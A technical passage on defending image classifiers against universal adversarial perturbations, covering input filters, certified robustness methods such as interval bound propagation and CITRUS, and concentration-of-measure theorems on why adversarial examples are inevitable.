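A filter makes most sense when the classifier has to stay as it is. Which filter to use then depends on what the defender can access. JPEG compression and smoothing work even if the classifier runs on someone else's server. Training a PRN requires gradients through the classifier, and HyperNeuron requires access to its hidden layers. Feature regeneration requires inserting new layers, which may not be possible if a supplier has locked the model or a regulator has approved its exact structure.

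A filter that takes little compute can also be worthwhile against attackers who won't adapt, such as someone who reuses a published pattern or a sticker printed before the defence existed. JPEG compression at quality 75 nearly halved the fooling rate of the 2016 pattern on GoogLeNet and lowered accuracy by about two points. The benefit could disappear once attackers learn of the filter. Keeping it secret may delay that, but an attacker can guess common filters and build one pattern that works through several of them.

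Detectors can make slow defences more practical. Co and colleagues suggest using HyperNeuron as a first check, followed by slower defences. If it flags about 5% of clean images, a purifier that runs only on flagged images would do roughly a twentieth of the work in normal use, and it would not reduce accuracy on the rest. Patterns that the detector misses would also bypass the purifier, so the adaptive test has to cover both.

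Filters can also supplement training, a point that *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) makes about input transformations in general. *Shield* trains the classifier on compressed images so that compression reduces clean accuracy less. Feature regeneration withstood adaptive attack after its units had trained on patterns made against the defended network, which is adversarial training of a few added layers. Feature regeneration has the strongest evidence of the methods above for a defender who can modify the network but doesn't want to retrain all of it.

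## Proving a limit on the damage any universal perturbation can do

The defences described so far were scored by attacking them, so a better attack could lower any of their scores. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a single image in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A seemingly robust digit classifier still recognised a handwritten eight under a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, but an exhaustive search within the same limit on perturbation size found a perturbation that made the classifier label the image a two.

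A certificate rules out such surprises by proving that, for every v within the budget,

P[k(x + v) = y] ≥ c,

where the number c is the certified accuracy. A program that looks for such proofs is called a verifier.

### Two inputs and one shift

The earlier toy classifier compares numbers with a threshold at 0. If its only inputs are −0.5 and +0.5 and the attacker has a budget of 1, a shift of −0.6 pushes +0.5 across the threshold, and a shift of +0.6 does the same to −0.5. A verifier that checks each input separately therefore can't certify either one, so its certified accuracy is 0%.

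Now suppose that both inputs must receive the same shift v. The margin of an input is its distance from the threshold on the correct side, and it is negative if the label is wrong. After the shift, the margins are

0.5 + v for the input +0.5, and 0.5 − v for the input −0.5.

The two values add up to 1 for every v, so at least one is always positive. This proves a certified accuracy of 50%. No better guarantee is possible, because the shift of −0.6 breaks one of the two inputs.

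### Bounding one input at a time

Most verifiers handle a single input. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it, and computes these ranges layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b produces ranges with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

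where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, never decreases, so the verifier can apply it to the two ends of each range.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate this with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the range for an image with both values at 0 and a budget of 1.

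1. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, the range is 0 to 2.
3. Subtracting from 2 gives a range of 0 to 2 for y.

If y is the margin of the correct label, certification requires y > 0 throughout its range, and the image narrowly fails this test. With a budget of 0.9, the same steps give y a range of 0.2 to 2, so the verifier certifies the image.

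The ranges in this example are exact, but IBP usually gives ranges that are too wide because it doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range of −2 to 2. In an ordinary deep network, these errors accumulate until the ranges are useless.

Gowal and colleagues found that training can largely fix this. IBP takes about as long as running the network twice, so they could include its worst-case scores in the training loss (the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label). They raised the perturbation budget gradually from zero, and training adjusted the networks until the ranges were fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their certified accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 21.8% for the previous best.

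Later methods are less strict in training. SABR applies IBP only to a small box around a perturbation that PGD has found, and TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. When Mao and colleagues retuned these methods under equal conditions, much of the reported progress disappeared. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP reached 35.3% certified accuracy and the best newer method 35.4%, although the newer method had higher clean accuracy (54.3% compared with 48.5%). At 2/255 the newer methods were still clearly better, reaching up to 64.4% certified accuracy compared with 56.0% for plain IBP.

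### Bounding many inputs together

Any certificate against input-specific attacks also holds against UAPs, because an input-specific attacker can choose the same perturbation for every input. But the certificate can greatly overestimate the damage a UAP can do, as the two-input example shows.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, published the first certification method that uses the fact that v is shared. It keeps v as an unknown all the way through the network. Each ReLU gets a straight line below it and another above it, and combining these lines gives, for image i and wrong label j,

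margin of the correct label over j ≥ aᵢⱼ · v + bᵢⱼ,

where the verifier computes the numbers aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ. In the tiny network above, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and the line 1 + (v₁ + v₂)/2 is never below the ReLU in that range. The margin is therefore at least 1 − (v₁ + v₂)/2.

A verifier that treats images separately would now insert the worst v for each image, which gives bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁, where ‖aᵢⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in aᵢⱼ. For the tiny network with a budget of 1, this bound is 0, so the image fails. A second image with the bound 1 + (v₁ + v₂)/2 would also fail. But the two bounds always add up to 2, so no single v can bring both down to zero, and the joint certificate is 50%.

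With more images and labels, the answer is too hard to find by adding up bounds by hand, so Zeng and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The program searches for the v within the budget that leaves the fewest images with all their bounds above zero. It has one yes-or-no variable for each image, recording whether the image is still safe, and one for each of that image's wrong labels, recording whether that label is the closest threat. For 100 images and ten classes, there are 100 + 900 = 1,000 of these variables, however large the network is. An exact description of the network would also need such variables for its neurons, which is why exact methods are limited to very small networks.

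The table gives certified accuracies from Zeng and colleagues. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The adversarial training used input-specific attacks.

| Dataset, network and training | Budget | Images separately | Images jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv-small, ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-big, ordinary | 4/255 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
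| MNIST, Conv-big, ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B, adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, adversarial | 1/255 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is an average over three runs of 100 images and varied by several points between runs. But the direction of the difference isn't in doubt, because joint reasoning can never give a lower figure when both methods start from the same linear bounds. Joint reasoning helps most in the middle of the range. When the linear bounds are very loose, some single v makes them all negative, so the joint method also returns zero.

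These verifiers are called relational because the property they prove relates several runs of the same network. According to Xu and Singh, two later relational verifiers, RaVeN and RACoon, give tighter bounds on worst-case UAP accuracy than the method of Zeng and colleagues. Standard tools have been slower to support such properties. The yearly competition for neural-network verifiers long used an input format that couldn't describe several runs of one network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that a new version of the format removes this restriction, though tools still fell back on the old version whenever they encountered an unsupported construct.

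### From a few images to all future ones

Joint verification gets slow as the number of images grows, so Xu and Singh split the test set into groups of five, find a guarantee for each group, and average the results. The average is a valid guarantee for the whole test set because no perturbation v can harm a group more than that group's own worst perturbation does.

But small groups weaken the guarantee. If half the inputs in a large population are −0.5 and half are +0.5, with the same threshold and budget as before, no shift can break more than half of them, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%. With random groups of five, the attacker can target the more common sign in each group, so the average guarantee is only 31%. It is 46% with groups of 100 and 0% if each input is its own group.

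The guarantee so far covers only the test images. Zeng and colleagues extend it to future images with a theorem. If the n certified images are an independent random sample of those the classifier will meet, then with probability at least 1 − ξ, its accuracy under every v in the budget is at least the certified accuracy on the sample minus t, where t is the solution of

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

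For 90% confidence (ξ = 0.1), t is 11.5 percentage points with 100 images, 3.5 with 1,000 and 1.1 with 10,000. For example, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 digits at 6/255 and concluded with at least 90% confidence that accuracy is above 84.73%.

The value of t doesn't have to allow for the infinite number of perturbations the attacker could choose from, because only the v that is worst for the population as a whole matters. That v doesn't depend on which images are in the sample, so accuracy under it differs between the sample and the population only by ordinary sampling error. The certificate is a minimum over all v, so it can't be higher than the sample accuracy under that v. The theorem does depend on the sample being representative, so the guarantee no longer applies if the camera or the lighting changes.

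### Training a network for a joint certificate

Xu and Singh's method, CITRUS, was the first to train networks specifically for certification against UAPs. They call a perturbation k-common if it causes errors on at least k inputs. Let E(k) be the average loss when each image receives the k-common perturbation that is worst for it. If the worst UAP breaks K inputs, then

loss under the worst UAP ≤ E(K) ≤ … ≤ E(2) ≤ E(1).

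E(1) corresponds to ordinary certified training, which penalises every perturbation that breaks even one image. A tighter bound would penalise the network less, but nobody can compute K in practice. CITRUS therefore aims at E(2), and approximates it in batches of five images:

1. For each image j, run PGD to find a perturbation vⱼ that attacks it.
2. Add vⱼ to each of the other four images, and use IBP to compute the worst-case loss in a small box around each result.
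3. Add up the 20 losses and update the weights to reduce the total.

CITRUS never trains an image against its own perturbation. In the two-input example, a shift of −0.8 causes +0.5 to be misclassified but moves −0.5 to −1.3, further from the threshold, so CITRUS would have nothing to correct. Ordinary certified training would penalise the classifier for both inputs, although no threshold could protect both. Xu and Singh tested the effect of adding each image's own perturbation back into training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

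The small boxes don't cover every perturbation in the budget, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust to all of them. The certificates come from running RACoon on the trained network. The next table compares CITRUS with whichever of IBP, SABR and TAPS had the highest certified accuracy in Xu and Singh's tests. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy against UAPs. MNIST budgets are fractions of the full brightness range, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

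| Dataset and budget | Best earlier method | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.2 / 98.7 (TAPS) | 99.3 / 98.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8 / 95.4 (SABR) | 99.0 / 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 / 66.6 (TAPS) | 83.5 / 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.4 / 41.6 (SABR) | 63.1 / 39.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 29.0 / 24.7 (TAPS) | 35.6 / 26.3 |

The gain is mainly in clean accuracy. It remains when competing methods are better tuned, at least on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best clean accuracy among the certified methods that Mao and colleagues retuned was 54.3%. Certified accuracy hardly changes, and at 8/255 it is lower than SABR's. The sampling theorem turns the 39.9% on 10,000 test images into a guarantee of about 38.8% on future images, at 90% confidence.

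Joint verification seems to help more than the new training does. SABR's published certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.1% against input-specific attacks. Xu and Singh certify 41.6% for it against universal ones, a gain of 6.5 points without retraining.

Training with CITRUS is slow. On one desktop graphics card, the CIFAR-10 network for 8/255 took almost 20 hours, compared with about four for SABR, and the TinyImageNet network took 60 hours. Verifying the CIFAR-10 test set took another 11 hours. Training time grows with the square of the batch size, but very small batches give poor certificates. If a pattern breaks one image in ten, a broken image has a 34% chance of sharing a batch of five with another broken image, but only a 10% chance in a batch of two.

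### Newer certificates for separate images

Recent training methods for input-specific robustness have partly caught up with CITRUS. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a network with IBP while it also learns to imitate an adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, their network reaches 40.1% clean and 28.2% certified accuracy, both higher than CITRUS's, and the certificate holds even if the attacker tailors the perturbation to each image. CITRUS is still ahead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 63.1% clean and 39.9% certified accuracy, against 53.7% and 35.8% for their network. Melis and colleagues had the advantage of a more exhaustive verifier, α,β-CROWN, but they certified each image separately, and a joint verifier could raise their certified accuracy against UAPs. A defender should try both methods and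 run a joint verifier on both networks.

Much larger networks can have certificates if their design limits how fast their outputs change. A network is L-Lipschitz if changing the input by a Euclidean distance d changes the list of output scores by at most L · d. No perturbation shorter than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

can then change the label. With a gap of 3 between the scores and L = 1, the safe distance is about 2.1. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, nearly every standard network without attention layers has some finite L, but the easy way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of the separate layers, which usually gives far too high a figure. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each would give 1,024 and shrink the safe distance to 0.002. Researchers therefore build networks whose constant they know in advance. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*,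 scaled this approach to models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, and improved certified accuracy by up to eight points at a budget of 1.

That budget is small for a UAP. The original experiments used an ℓ2 budget of about 7.8. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a pattern of length 1 spread equally over every value changes each by only 1/388, or about two-thirds of one brightness step. The formula also depends only on the length of v, so it does not use the fact that all images receive the same v. Randomised smoothing, which certifies an averaged version of a classifier by testing the classifier under Gaussian noise, also treats each input separately.

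### How much a low certificate tells a defender

A low certified accuracy can mean that the network is weak or that the proof is loose. For networks given certified training, looseness is usually a minor factor, at least against input-specific attacks. In Mao and colleagues' tests at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP gave a certified accuracy of 35.3%, and accuracy under their strongest attack was 35.5%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so a better verifier could add at most 0.2 percentage points, and the low result is mostly due to the network itself.

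Adversarially trained networks are harder to certify. One kept 72.4% accuracy under attack at 2/255, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is as wide for UAPs. Xu and Singh could certify only 0.9% accuracy for universal adversarial training at 8/255 and 1.5% for its class-wise version. The class-wise version had kept 94.8% under attack in tests by Benz and colleagues, so its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 1.5% and 94.8%.

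This makes the choice between the two kinds of training harder than it looks from the certificates. The CITRUS network has a clean accuracy of 63.1%, so its accuracy under the worst UAP can't exceed that. The class-wise network did over 30 points better against the strongest pattern that Benz and colleagues found. CITRUS is the better choice only for a defender who needs a guarantee, or who thinks a much stronger attack probably exists.

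Certificates can also be a poor way to rank defences. Zeng and colleagues propose using them for this, but in their own results an undefended network had a certified accuracy of 0.3% at 16/255, even though no attack pushed its accuracy below 98.6%. (They label the dataset as CIFAR-10, though a clean accuracy of 99% suggests it was MNIST.) Networks trained against UAPs had certified accuracies of 24% to 29%, and one trained with ordinary PGD had 31%, while all of them kept about 99% accuracy under attack. The certified figures mostly reflect how easy each network is to verify.

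In practice, these methods are limited mainly by network size and perturbation budget. Xu and Singh's networks have seven layers, and Zeng and colleagues say that scaling their method to ImageNet models is an open problem. In their tests, the largest digit network had the worst certificates, probably because bounds loosen as they pass through more layers. The largest budget either work uses for colour images is 8/255, on 32-by-32-pixel images, whereas attacks on full-size ImageNet photographs usually use 10/255.

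The reliability of a certificate also depends on the software that computes it. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step, so an image very close to the decision boundary may get a different label in practice. Their competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. A defender relying on a certificate should therefore also run the strongest available UAP attack. If accuracy under that attack falls below the certified figure, the proof, the software or the test contains an error.

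## What concentration of measure proves about adversarial examples

A certificate limits the harm that perturbations can do to one network. Several theorems from 2018 instead prove that, for certain input distributions, small perturbations can fool every possible classifier on most inputs. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional distributions in which nearly all the probability lies close to any set that contains a substantial share of it. If a classifier's errors form such a set, nearly every input is close to an error.

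### Nearly all of a sphere is close to its equator

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, 10% of the surface lies within a height of 0.1 of the equator, whichever axis defines the equator. In 500 dimensions, the share is about 97.5%. In 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image, 95% of the surface lies within a height of 0.005.

This happens because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so their average is 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n. The height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is tiny when n is large.

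A classifier that splits the sphere at the equator therefore has almost every input within a short step of the other label. Changing the shape of the boundary doesn't help if each label still covers half the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which goes back to Paul Lévy, a half sphere has the smallest ε-expansion of any set that covers half the sphere. The ε-expansion of a set is the set together with every point within distance ε of it, so any other set of that size comes within ε of at least as much of the sphere.

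The concentration function turns this into a number for any space with a distance and a probability measure μ:

α(ε) = the largest possible value of 1 − μ(A_ε), over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2,

where A_ε is the ε-expansion of A. In other words, α(ε) is the most probability that can stay further than ε from a set containing half of it. For the sphere, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the bound

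α(ε) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

(Shafahi is also the first author of the work on universal adversarial training.)

A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, with α(ε) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ε²n), where the constants k₁ and k₂ don't depend on n. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) lists many examples, including the sphere, a Gaussian distribution scaled to an average length of 1, and the solid cube scaled to a diameter of 1. Lists of n independent random values are also an example if distance is the share of positions where two lists differ.

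### The sphere theorem in steps

In the proof by Shafahi and colleagues, every input is a point on the unit sphere, and a classifier gives each point one of several labels. The proof applies to any label c that covers at most half of the sphere, which excludes at most one label.

1. Let R be the region with label c. Its complement, where the classifier gives some other label, covers at least half the sphere.
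2. Expand the complement by ε. The expanded set contains every point that already has another label or could get one after a move of at most ε.
3. By the isoperimetric inequality, the expanded set covers at least as much as an expanded half sphere, which is at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
4. What remains is the safe set, the points with label c whose surroundings all have label c out to distance ε. It covers at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
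5. Inputs from class c may be more common in some places than others. Let V be the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the sphere. The chance that a random input from the class falls in the safe set is at most V times the area of the set.

So for a random input from class c, the probability that it is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

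With n = 150,528 dimensions, V = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees that a move of 1% of the sphere's radius is enough to cause an error on at least 99.97% of inputs. For a moderately uneven class with V = 1,000, a move of 0.012 is still enough for 98.8%. But V can grow exponentially with n, in which case the bound may guarantee nothing.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the region R, how the classifier was trained or how many parameters it has. It shows that an adversarial example exists but doesn't find one.

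### The cube

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, where no single shape has the smallest expansion at every size. Shafahi and colleagues therefore use the result for Gaussian distributions. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Applying Φ to each value of a random Gaussian vector gives a random point spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so points a distance d apart in the Gaussian space end up at most about 0.4d apart in the cube. Points within about 2.5ε of each other in the Gaussian space therefore end up within ε of each other in the cube. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then shows that the ε-expansion of any set filling half the cube has volume at least Φ(√(2π) · ε).

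The rest of the proof is the same as for the sphere. If U is the highest density of class c, with 1 meaning an even spread over the cube, the share of its inputs that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The original statement of the theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this to −πε², which the proof supports. The original appendix omits a factor of one half from its formula for the tail of the bell curve, and this makes the stated theorem false. For example, if a classifier splits a high-dimensional cube by whether the values average more than 1/2, the safe share on one side at ε = 2 is about 2.1 × 10⁻¹², more than twice what the original formula allows.

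With U = 1 and ε = 1, the corrected bound is 1 − 0.0432/6.283, so at least 99.3% of inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example. For inputs with 150,528 values, the cube's diameter is about 388 (√150,528), so a perturbation of length 1 is tiny by comparison.

But part of the 99.3% comes from ordinary errors. A class with U = 1 is spread evenly over the whole cube, and at least half of the cube has other labels, so the classifier gets at least half of that class's inputs wrong before any attack. If two classes each fill half the cube, then U = 2 and the bound is 98.6%. With 1,000 classes that each fill a thousandth of the cube, U = 1,000. The bound then gives no guarantee at ε = 1, but it reaches 91% at ε = 1.5 and 99.97% at ε = 2.

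### What shrinks exponentially, and what doesn't

The table gives the cube bound for U = 1 and the size of the perturbation relative to the cube's diameter for three kinds of image.

| ε (ℓ2 length) | Largest possible safe share | ε as a share of the diameter: 28 × 28 grey | 32 × 32 colour | 224 × 224 colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 0.69% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.26% |
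| 1.5 | 0.009% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.39% |
| 2 | 0.00003% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 0.52% |

The safe share falls exponentially with the square of ε. For a given safe share, the perturbation's length is the same in every dimension, while the image's length grows like √n, where n is the number of values in the image. Relative to the image, the perturbation therefore shrinks like 1/√n, not exponentially, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many values.

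If the average change per value is fixed instead, the dimension n appears in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write the mean squared change as γ = ε²/n, which turns the bound into 1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)). For U = 1 and γ = 0.0001, equivalent to a change of about 2.5 brightness steps in every value, the largest possible safe share is 44% for a 28 by 28 grey image and about 10⁻²² for a 224 by 224 colour one.

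These comparisons hold U fixed, but adding pixels to the same pictures can raise it. Shafahi and colleagues prove this with an enlarged version of the MNIST digits, in which each pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels. The perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier becomes b times as long, but so does the image. The limit on robustness stays the same relative to the image because the rise in U cancels the gain from the extra dimensions. For the theorem to give a strong limit, the inputs must be spread out as well as high-dimensional. Whether photographs are spread out is an empirical question.

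The choice of norm also matters. For the ℓ∞ norm, the cube bound is no better than for ℓ2, and at the usual budget of 10/255 it guarantees nothing. A better proof couldn't fix this, as shown by a classifier that only checks whether one input value is above 1/2. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 10/255 can change the label of only 7.8% of them. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1 can change the label of all of them by altering that value by up to half the brightness range.

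Shafahi and colleagues also prove a bound for attacks that change a few values by any amount. If the attacker can change k of the n values, the share of inputs at risk is at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). With U = 1, changing about 890 of the 150,528 values is enough to put 99% of inputs at risk.

### From a few errors to many

Mahloujifar and colleagues start from the classifier's existing mistakes. Let E be its error region, the set of inputs that it labels wrongly. Their theorem has two stages:

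- if the error rate μ(E) is greater than α(b₁), at least half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error;
- a further distance b₂ then brings all but α(b₂) of the inputs within reach of an error.

The first stage has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose less than half of the inputs lie within b₁ of E, and call the remaining inputs S. Since S has at least half the probability, the b₁-expansion of S misses at most α(b₁) of the probability. That is less than the probability of E, so the expansion must overlap E. Some error is then within b₁ of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S. The second stage applies the definition of α to the half already covered.

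On a sphere with 150,528 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts 99% of inputs within about 0.015 of an error. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises this distance only to 0.021, so even a large improvement in accuracy would add very little robustness.

Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the required perturbation can seem to scale differently depending on the units. It is of order 1/√n in a space scaled to a diameter of about 1, and of order √n if distance is the number of values changed. The relative size is the same in both cases, because the maximum distance in the second is n. For instance, if all 150,528 values were independent, an error rate of 1% would let an attacker cause errors on 99% of inputs by changing at most about 1,180 values in each.

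The theorem doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, which has no error region, whereas the cube theorem does. The difference comes from what counts as an adversarial example. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), by the same three researchers, distinguishes three definitions:

- prediction change: the classifier's label for the altered input differs from its label for the original;
- corrupted instance: the label for the altered input differs from the correct label of the original;
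- error region: the label for the altered input is wrong for the altered input itself.

For photographs and small perturbations the three nearly coincide, because a faint change almost never alters what a photograph shows. In the spaces that the theorems describe, the three can differ. The cube theorem holds for any way of dividing the cube, including the correct one. If the classes are spread out enough for the bound to be informative, most inputs are therefore close to inputs that correctly belong to another class. Some of the "adversarial examples" are then inputs whose correct label has changed, and a classifier is right to give them a new label.

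Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the error-region version on an artificial task, which was to tell whether a point came from a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This average distance is largest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, and nearly all the other points are close to the equator.

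They then trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The formula gives about 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million, so the network was close to the best possible for that rate. Networks with very different designs also came close to the limit, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters.

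A simpler network, which could only learn an ellipsoid as its boundary, found a perfect solution to this task when given unlimited training data, and it had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong in most directions and it had adversarial examples. For the two spheres, better accuracy brings robustness only once the error rate is extremely small.

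Gilmer and colleagues also draw a conclusion about detectors. The same geometry puts most ordinary errors close to correctly classified points, so an adversarial example on the sphere need not show any sign of tampering. This argument is about single inputs, so it doesn't rule out detecting a pattern that many inputs share.

### Generated images and a general condition

The sphere and the cube are crude models of images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that images come from a generator, a function g that turns a list z of d random Gaussian numbers into a picture. (Two of the three also worked on the original UAP paper.) The generator has to be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance s changes the image by at most L · s. If no label covers more than half the images, the share that a perturbation of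 size η can push into another class is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83%. The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to z, then uses smoothness to extend the result to the images.

The result depends on d, the number of random inputs to the generator, and not directly on the number of pixels. Once the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, that length is about √d. If L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is then 20% of the length of a typical image when d = 100, which is perceptible, but only 2% when d = 10,000.

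For a generator with 100 inputs trained on CIFAR-10, the bound implies that any classifier will change its label on at least a quarter of images after some perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's length. The measured distance for an adversarially trained network was 0.2% of the image's length, so the bound allows classifiers about 50 times as robust. Fawzi and colleagues think the bound may be loose because their smoothness assumption is conservative.

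The theorem applies to people classifying images as well as to networks. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many inputs.

They also show how to turn robustness among realistic images into robustness against arbitrary perturbations. Before classifying an input, the defender replaces it with the nearest image that the generator can produce. If the original classifier resists changes of size r from one generated image to another, the new one resists any change smaller than r/2. Purifiers do something similar, but they find the nearest realistic image only approximately.

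Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, unifies most of these results under one condition, Talagrand's transportation inequality. If a class's distribution were a heap of sand to be reshaped into another distribution, the condition would require the root-mean-square distance the sand travels to be at most σ√(2K). K is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and σ is a constant that acts as the class's natural noise level.

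Now let the second distribution be the same class restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate is e, then K = ln(1/e). Moving every input into the error set therefore takes an average distance of at most

ε₀ = σ√(2 ln(1/e)).

Dohmatob shows that for perturbations of length ε above a threshold ε₀, accuracy under attack is at most exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)). The threshold is about 3σ for an error rate e of 1%, and 5.3σ for one in a million. By comparison, two random inputs from a Gaussian class with noise σ in each of 150,528 values are typically about 550σ apart. The bound applies only if the classifier makes some errors, since ε₀ is infinite when e = 0. It also requires a condition on the data distribution, which holds for Gaussian classes, for uniform distributions over a sphere or cube, and for the output of a smooth generator with Gaussian inputs.

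Dohmatob's version for the ℓ∞ norm, in which the critical change per value falls to ε₀/√n, can't be right in general. Suppose the values are independent standard Gaussians and the classifier errs exactly when the first exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.1 raises the error rate to only 1.3%, but with 150,528 values the formula predicts an accuracy of practically zero. This counterexample doesn't affect the ℓ2 result.

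### The premises side by side

| Theorem | Distribution of inputs | Distance | Definition of adversarial example | Applies to a perfect classifier? | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Each class on the unit sphere, with limited peak density | Along the surface; also valid for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Corrupted instance | Yes | Input-specific |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Each class in the unit cube, with limited peak density | ℓ2 and others, but no useful bound for ℓ∞ at 10/255 | Corrupted instance | Yes | Input-specific |
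| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space, such as a normal Lévy family | The space's own distance | Error region | No | Input-specific |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over two concentric spheres | ℓ2 | Error region | No | Input-specific |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | Prediction change | Yes | Input-specific |
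| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | Along the data, or ℓ2 in ordinary space | Corrupted instance | No | Input-specific |

Higham (2023) points out in *Can We Rely on AI?* that avoiding such a result requires breaking one of its assumptions, for example by reducing the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the result can also be avoided if the density of a class has an extremely high peak, or if the classifier can answer "don't know", although an attacker could then push images into that category. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere argument alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

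Later work shows that, for some distributions, a defence cannot rely on adversarial examples taking too long to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a power of the dimension. It builds on earlier research that found such attacks for inputs made of independent values.

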